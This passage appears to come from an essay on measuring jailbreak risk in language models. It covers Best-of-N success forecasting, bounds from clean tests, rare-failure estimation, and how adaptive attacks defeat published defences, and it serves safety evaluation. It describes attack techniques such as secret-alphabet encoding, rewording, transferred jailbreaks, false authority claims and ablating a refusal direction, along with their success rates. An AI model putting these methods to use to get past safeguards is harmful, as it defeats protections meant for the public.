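A developer rarely wants to pay for thousands of attempts at every request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that forecasts ASR@N from a much smaller test.

The obvious shortcut is to make, say, 100 attempts at each request, treat the observed success rate as p, and put it into the formula. This goes wrong for stubborn requests. One with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, and the shortcut then treats it as unbreakable, although 1,000 attempts would break it 63% of the time. SABER avoids this by estimating the whole distribution at once:

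1. Make M attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, and find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low p without fixing it at zero.
3. Use the fact that, for a Beta distribution and a large N, the unbroken share follows a simple law, in which Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions: 1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)
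4. Replace the constant in front with something the test has measured directly. Dividing the law at N attempts by the same law at M attempts makes the constant cancel, which leaves the "anchored" estimator: ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) × (M/N)^α

For example, Mixed has an ASR@100 of 34.5% and an α of 0.2, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.655 × 0.1^0.2, or about 59%. The exact value is 58%.

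Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using the same 159 requests as Hughes's team. They measured the true rates by making 10,000 attempts per request. SABER's forecasts of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the shortcut's by 12.04. For scrambled text against GPT-4.1 mini, for example, the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the shortcut 77.2%.

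The parameter α sets how quickly retries raise an attack's success rate, so the attack that does better on one attempt can do worse over many. ADV-LLM, an attack in which a specially trained model writes a suffix for each request, beats scrambled text on a single attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, where the fitted distributions imply success rates of about 27% and 15%. But α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for scrambling. Scrambling is ahead by 15 attempts, so a tester who compared the two on one attempt would have prepared for the wrong attack. At 1,000 attempts, scrambling has succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

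These forecasts assume a Beta distribution, which is convenient and passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have more requests that almost always or almost never failed than a Beta distribution would predict. A pure Beta model also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for systems like Split, in which a fixed share of requests has p = 0 and ASR@N levels off below 100%. But no finite test can distinguish a p of zero from a very small one, which is also a problem when estimating rare failures.

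Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two open-weight Qwen models and found that the exponent kept growing with N. The Beta model, fitted on 100 attempts, misjudged the share of unbroken requests by a typical factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. A rival model, in which log p roughly follows a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. If this holds more widely, SABER will tend to understate the risk at very large budgets, since hard-to-break requests are scarcer than it implies. Feng and colleagues also report that their remaining errors are more often underestimates. They have good evidence for forecasts that stretch ten times beyond the data, but Biroli's results are a reason for caution about forecasts that stretch a hundred times beyond it.

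### When attempts are not independent

The repeated-attempt formula and SABER both assume that attempts are independent and that the attack stays the same. Either assumption can fail, and the resulting estimate may be too high or too low, depending on how it fails.

Retrying is pointless if every attempt gets the same reply, as happens when the same message is sent to a model with its randomness switched off. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that the N in Best-of-N is therefore meaningful only if the attempts really differ, and recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct replies to a request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1, so nearly every attempt produced a different reply. The formula also overstates the danger when a defence keeps track of earlier attempts. If a company suspends an account after 20 suspicious messages,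 for example, attempts 21 to 1,000 never happen unless the attacker has more accounts.

A forecast that holds p constant will instead be too low when the attacker learns, because a person who reads each refusal and rewords the request has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. Biroli states that the model does not cover attacks that refine their prompts step by step. SABER does not cover them either, and Feng and colleagues warn that α and β apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. Against GPT-4.1 mini, switching from scrambled text to Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to write jailbreaks, raises α from 0.37 to 0.99.

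Even stating the number of attempts may not fully specify an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna 7B. One wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, and the other rewrites it repeatedly. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 replies, spread over five separate searches, and the story was allowed one. It trailed by 50 points when both attacks were allowed five replies, which left rewriting with a single search. The experiment changed the number of replies and the number of searches together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

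### What to report beside the average

The most direct remedy is to publish ASR@N for several values of N. The three invented systems have success rates of 76%, 35% and 1.4% at 100 attempts, so the same figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's chemical benchmark would give a good indication of which one it resembles. Official documents have begun to report results this way. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

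A curve of this kind doesn't show which requests fail, and its far end may depend on very few of them. Biroli found that once N is large enough, the hardest request in the test set alone determines the curve's shape. False alarms also accumulate as N grows, so a perfectly safe system could produce the curve in Even. When Nguyen and colleagues took 100 replies per request from Llama 2 7B, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases put the success rate at 100%, and a stricter one put it at 50%.

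A histogram of p across requests shows how much p varies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reduces it to three groups of requests: those that stay safe under repeated sampling, those that fail only on repetition, and those that fail at once. A single-attempt test misses the second group. The size of that group depends on the number of attempts, because a request that fails once in 10,000 attempts looks safe after 100. The histogram also doesn't show the content of the failing requests.

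If a single number has to do, it can describe the bad end of the distribution instead of the middle. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports upper quantiles next to the usual average, up to the 99th percentile of a harm score over 700 requests. Its score is a classifier's estimate for one reply, but testers could do the same with p. Another option is the mean of the worst few percent, a measure that Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, borrow from risk analysis. The three invented systems come out as follows:

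| System | Average p | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mixed | 1.4% | 7% | 15% | 12% |
| Split | 1.4% | 0% | 100% | 28% |

The 95th percentile makes Split look perfect, because the requests that always fail all lie beyond it. The mean of the worst 5% includes them, but it can't distinguish a few requests that always fail from a larger number that fail fairly often. This mean is also easy to overestimate. With 100 attempts per request, the worst 5% in Even would seem to fail about 4% of the time through luck alone.

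Abhishek and colleagues used their measure to score 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. They studied bias and unreliable information, so the results are limited evidence about misuse, but they show that a model with a worse average can do better in its worst cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly worse average score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449, where lower is better) but a better score on its worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78). That 5% is only about 45 prompts, and some neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable, so Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers rather than ranking them individually.

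Testers can also report the worst category or setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by environment. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. An average of the two environments would mislead users of both. However, results can also vary widely within the worst category, and if a test has many small categories, one may rank worst by chance.

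### Spread over attack settings

An attack has an average of its own. Most jailbreak methods come with settings, such as a choice of template or the number of examples to include, and researchers often publish the result for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to go with it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) expresses how far the best setting stands above the average one:

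VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks.

Both measures were tested on bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a secret alphabet through examples and then makes the harmful request in that alphabet. The test covered 36 settings of the attack on 100 HarmBench requests.

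| Model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The 17% for Llama 3.1 8B omits 26 requests on which the attack succeeded under some other setting, so someone who read only that figure would wrongly suppose that 83 of the 100 requests were safe from this attack. The strongest objection, according to Maple and colleagues, is that the best result is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They keep that result in their proposal, but reply that an attacker can also switch settings, so even the best result understates the number of exposed requests. Their reply seems right, though limited. Counting the requests that fail under any setting takes little extra work, because anyone who has searched for the best setting already has the data.

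Both measures can mislead, though. Trying 36 settings means making 36 attempts at each request, so testers would have to give the best setting 36 attempts too to show that the settings complement each other. VSM depends on which settings the testers include. On Mistral 7B, the attack worked best in the six settings that left all 26 letters unchanged, and so left the request in plain English. VSM is 0.19 for those six alone and 0.80 for all 36, mainly because the attack rarely worked in the other 30, where the request was in code. A researcher could raise or lower VSM by adding or dropping such settings.

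## What a clean test says about rare failures in use

With its production safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused all of SecureBio's requests about evading biosecurity screening. The third premise is that few or no failures in testing mean few failures in use. How strongly a perfect result like this one supports that premise depends on how many requests the testers tried and how many attempts attackers will make.

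### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of producing a harmful reply, and that testers make n independent attempts. The chance that all n come back clean is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean result would be very unlikely, so testers can work out how large p could be before that chance dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, because the next patient may still have one.

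Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. If a model refused all 313, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/313, or about 1%. That bound is not an estimate of the rate, because a clean result is consistent with a true rate of either zero or 0.9%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million clean attempts.

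| True failure rate | Chance that 313 tests all come back clean | Clean tests needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | about 3 million |

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), seven of eight well-known public test sets contain enough prompts for a clean result to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, can't rule out 0.1%. The paper recommends that laboratories publish the upper bound on the failure rate alongside a clean result, which requires no further testing because they already know the number of prompts.

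A test with a few failures still gives a bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. The bound is about 4.7/n with one failure in n tests and about 6.3/n with two, so a model that answered two of the 313 requests would have a bound of 2%.

Testers can easily overstate n by counting repeated attempts at the same request. Suppose they pick 100 requests at random, try each one 30 times, and see no failures. For the share of requests that always fail, n is 100 and the bound is 3%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 separate requests would give. Split, the invented system in which 1.4% of requests always fail, would pass this test 24% of the time, because that is how often the 100 requests would include none of the bad ones. The bound also doubles if the judge misses half of the harmful replies.

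### From a rate to a day's use

A failure rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a service that receives a million such requests a day should expect one failure daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, gives the general formula:

Expected failures = number of requests × failure rate

The same paper calls this a first-order approximation, since it treats requests as independent and leaves out users who adapt.

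An expected number of one doesn't mean that a failure happens every day. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. On the remaining 37% of days there are no failures, and on about 26% there are two or more. (Angell and colleagues put the daily chance at about 1 in a footnote, which confuses it with the expected number.)

The expected number of failures in use depends on the number of harmful requests, which may be a tiny part of the traffic and which only the developer can estimate. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 harmful requests a day and had no failures in a test of 313 similar requests. The 95% upper bound on its expected failures would be about 960 a day. To be equally confident that it would average no more than one failure a year, over 36.5 million harmful requests, the developer would need about 110 million test attempts without a failure. In general,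 limiting the expected number of failures to one takes about three clean test attempts for every harmful request in real use.

### The older argument from aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft computers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for passenger planes is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend that figure as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But they worry that nobody could show by testing that a computer meets the requirement.

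Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed, so waiting for a single copy to fail would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate. Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from six programs that engineers had tested and repaired, and found that reaching the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

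Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate:

Chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The same formula works for requests instead of hours. A model that has refused 313 harmful requests has an even chance of refusing all of the next 313 and about a 3% chance of refusing all of the next 10,000.

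A developer can also cite evidence from before the test, such as the model's refusal training and any good record of its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini agree that such evidence counts, but they show that it has to be very strong. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, an observer has to believe nearly that much before the test begins. A record of past successes doesn't justify such a belief. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it has worked n times out of n, the expected chance that it works again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful models this is 6/7, which leaves about a 14% chance that the sixth falls short, even if it closely resembles the other five.

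The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards, but time is much less of an obstacle. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that rarely receives an input, provided that each test is quick. In their example, a system with one input a month would need 16 days of testing at a tenth of a second per test. A developer can send harmful requests to thousands of copies of a model at once, without waiting for users to think of them. Angell and colleagues generated more than 15 million replies, so a large developer could afford the 3 million clean attempts that a bound of one in a million requires. The 110 million in the example above would be expensive, but far more practical than a million years of testing.

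The difficulty then shifts to checking the replies. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their argument after 20 years. They observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle" (the means of deciding whether an output is correct) matter more. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because that depends on the system and the budget. For a chatbot, the oracle is the judge. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 3 million refusals will produce 3,000 false alarms, and somebody has to read them all before calling the test clean.

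Frequent updates create another difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Developers often revise their models and filters, sometimes in the middle of testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Strictly speaking, a clean run gives a bound only for the version tested. Most revisions are small, so results from the previous version are still some evidence, but a change that affects only a few requests can invalidate a bound of one in a million.

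### Making rare failures common

The rule of three uses only whether each attempt failed. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from the same number of attempts. According to Angell and colleagues, early work by Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a randomly drawn input would make a model produce one particular output, with the model's randomness switched off. Angell's team instead keeps the request fixed and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful reply.

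The team sampled 10,000 replies per request from Llama 3.1 8B and the other models. Sampling this many reveals harmful replies that a single try misses, but it took 3.13 million replies per model. Even 10,000 samples give a poor estimate of a probability near one in 10,000, because on average they contain only one failure.

Importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events, reduces the cost. Testers build a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample replies from it, and then correct for the fact that they made misbehaviour more likely:

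Estimated p = (1/k) × Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The xᵢ are k replies from the unsafe version. P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write that exact reply, Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. Suppose also that every harmful reply is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. In 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the testers would probably have seen no failures.

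To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it while the model writes makes the model comply more often. An unsafe version that differs too much from the original is of little use because a few replies get very large weights and dominate the estimate. The team therefore blended the two models' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the start of each reply, and searched for the settings that gave the most stable results.

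On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that about 500 are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model, but an outside tester who can only send messages to GPT-6.2 Astra can't. It also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, since the formula estimates how often the judge would flag a reply, rightly or wrongly. The method's estimates agreed with ordinary sampling, but that comparison covers only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 replies. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful reply at five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount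 of ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues used the more efficient estimates to study the effect of wording. They asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of answering it harmfully. Rewording it as a request for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances raised the chance to 28%. This was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. Still, a tester who had sampled the original wording a million times would probably have seen no failures, and so would have missed the risk to an ordinary user who happened to choose the other wording.

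### Forecasting the worst request

If wording matters this much, testers need to know about requests that are not in their test set. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of n new requests will have a failure probability above some threshold:

Chance = 1 − (share of test requests at or below the threshold)^n

If 1% of the test requests exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The team checked the approach by randomly dividing its 7,725 rewrites into a test set and a simulated deployment, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy check, because a random division puts rewrites of the same request on both sides. The formula fails when the threshold is higher than anything in the test set, because the predicted chance is then zero for any number of new requests.

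Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the test set. Their question is how likely the most dangerous of, say, 100,000 requests will be to produce harmful output, given a test on only 1,000. They call a request's failure probability its elicitation probability, and their method, which they name the Gumbel-tail method, works as follows:

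1. Estimate p for every request in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest scores. For each one, compute S, the share of test requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

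The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is roughly a straight line in the score.

For example, suppose that the most dangerous 1% of 1,000 test requests have a p of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least 10^−4. Moving ten times further into the tail shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold move shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to have a p of 10^−1.78, or about one in 60. This forecast comes from a test in which no request failed more than about once in 10,000 tries, and a count of passes and failures could not have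 produced it.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to four models from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The absolute errors averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

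A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance about safety. A simple method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests underestimated the true value in 72% of cases, because typical requests determine most of the curve's shape but carry little information about the worst ones. The Gumbel-tail method, which concentrates on the tail, did so less often, but a developer who relied on it would still have been too optimistic in 34% of cases.

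Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing instructions, which the researchers could compute without generating any replies. A model can give the same help in many other words, so this probability is a rough substitute for the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

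Jones and colleagues also point out that many small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries had a p of 0.00001, no single query would look dangerous, but the chance of at least one harmful answer across the set would again be 63%. They therefore forecast this combined risk as well, and with 1,000 test queries their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, because they needed the true values to check the forecasts. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, which is only a few steps further on a logarithmic scale, but the evidence for extending it that far is thin. The line is fitted to ten points, so a different random test set can change its slope, and Biroli's results on repeated attempts show that a curve can fit well over the range of a test and become inaccurate beyond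 it.

### Measuring rare behaviour from outside

People without access to a model's weights can use a different method, RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026). It requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. The method breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones.

The user chooses a score for how extreme a reply is, such as its length, and a target, such as 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). RareTrap then sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets a new threshold. RareTrap makes small changes to the surviving prompts and keeps only the new prompts whose replies exceed the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each round raises the threshold and multiplies the estimated probability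 of exceeding it by 0.1. The rounds end when at least a tenth of the replies reach the target.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the prompts in the last round produced replies that reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of such a reply was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. That many ordinary random prompts would have produced only one or two replies of that length, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

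These results concern overlong or repetitive replies, which waste computing power but don't help anyone build a weapon. Applying the method to misuse would be harder. Reply length rises gradually, so RareTrap can always find prompts that bring it a little closer to the target. Refusals vary much less, so if 999 of 1,000 replies are flat refusals with a harm score of zero, RareTrap can't pick out a best tenth to keep. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates.

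The random prompts are also unlike anything a person would type. RareTrap generates them by picking points in a small language model's mathematical space of word fragments and turning those points into text. Replacing this small model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, because it changed which prompts were likely. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

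### When real requests differ from test requests

Better sampling cannot remove this dependence on the choice of prompts. A clean test bounds the failure rate for the population of requests the testers sampled, and the bound applies to real use only if real requests come from the same population. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that queries have the same distribution in the test as in use. Littlewood and Strigini applied the same condition to ordinary software in 1993. They noted that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at a new site from tests at an old one.

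Ordinary use can break the assumption without ill intent. People phrase requests in ways that testers didn't think of, and they find new uses for a model as it becomes more capable. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past conversations or a small trial release. OpenAI similarly simulates realistic conversations, although Eshra and colleagues note that these simulations lose precision when a behaviour is very rare. Jones and colleagues also propose continuing the forecasts after release, using the highest p seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to a failure. This would use real queries and catch gradual changes, but only after the public has access to the model.

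With these precautions, a large clean test can be good evidence about people who type a harmful request in their own words and give up when the model refuses. Their requests change little from month to month, and one person's failed attempt doesn't help the next person succeed.

An attacker who adapts violates the assumption by looking for requests on which the system fails. The failure rate in a test is an average, Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of attempts that go to request i and pᵢ is the probability that the system fails on it. Testers set the shares when they choose their sample. An attacker who learns from each refusal shifts attempts towards the requests with the highest pᵢ, so the average rises even though no pᵢ has changed.

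Suppose one wording in ten million always gets a harmful answer and all the others are safe. Testers who tried 3 million wordings at random would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If they saw none, they would report an upper bound of one in a million on the average failure rate, which would be correct, since the true rate is ten times lower. But an attacker who found the wording would succeed every time, and if the attacker posted it online, thousands of people could succeed on the same day. The expected number of failures would then depend on how fast the wording spread, and multiplying the tested rate by the number of requests would greatly underestimate it.

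Testers can search for such wordings instead of sampling at random. Jones and colleagues observe that this replaces one uncertainty with another. A search may turn up a failure so rare that no user would encounter it, and it may miss a common one because it tried the wrong kind of prompt.

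## Attacks that the test did not contain

Gray Swan's 1.4% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the success rate of attacks people devised in past contests. The fourth premise is that these attacks represent the ones the system will face in use.

### Why a larger test may not help

Suppose a system faces four kinds of attack and its testers know only three of them. The known kinds succeed 0.5%, 1.2% and 2.5% of the time, an average of 1.4%. The fourth succeeds 60% of the time. With 1,000 attempts spread over the three known kinds, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.7% to 2.1%, and with 100,000 attempts it narrows to 1.3% to 1.5%. But if attackers used all four kinds equally often, the true success rate would be 16%, and if they used only the fourth, it would be 60%.

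The extra 99,000 attempts reduced the sampling error, which comes from trying only some of the possible attempts, but not the much larger error caused by the missing kind of attack. The same limit applies to tools for deciding when to stop a test. One such tool, optstop from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. On the invented system, it could stop early with a precise estimate of 1.4%.

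### Static, transferred and adaptive attacks

A transferred attack is a static attack developed against one system and used unchanged on another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) counts an attack as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of how the defence works, and accepts no limits except those in the threat model.

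By these definitions, an attack's category can change when it is used on a different model. A contestant who rewords a prompt until it defeats a particular model is attacking adaptively. When Gray Swan later runs the same prompt on a model that was not in the contest, the prompt is a transferred attack.

Transferred attacks can be enough to expose a weak system. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only direct requests. But a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged 100% of the time. Two further attacks, which relied on false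 claims of authority and a faked safety assessment, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

A low success rate for transferred attacks is harder to interpret. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. If the same holds for chemical misuse, a new model that is more robust than the contest's targets will score well against attacks developed for those targets, but the score will be little evidence of how well it resists attacks designed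 for it.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers learned to distrust static tests from earlier attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual attack computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction and repeats.

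Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient that the usual attack follows, so the attack could no longer find the images that fooled the classifier, even though they still existed. One of these defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and paddings and brought the accuracy down to 0%. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

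Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only well-known tools. The papers proposing those defences had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. So it is not enough for a developer to say it tested "adaptively" unless it also explains what the attackers adapted to.

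One of the nine defences from 2018 held up. It trained the classifier on fresh attacks against its current version, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with its designers' claims. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this method scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models. It finds that more than a decade of work has produced no defence that combines scalability, proven guarantees and practical robustness.

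### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences of four types:

- three that add instructions or markers to the prompt
- three that train the model on known attacks
- four that put a separate filter around the model
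- two that use a hidden check the attacker isn't supposed to know about

Two of the defences address jailbreaks, and the other ten address prompt injection.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. A gradient method used the model's internals to choose changes to the prompts. A reinforcement-learning method trained an attacking model, which made five tries per session over 32 sessions for each target. A search method had one language model rewrite earlier attempts and another score them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The fourth method relied on people, who attacked the models in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

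In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%, and the attack on Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, succeeded on every request. The next table shows some of the prompt injection results for two models. The static attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents, and the adaptive attack is the search.

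| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it did not show that some versions were much easier to break than others.

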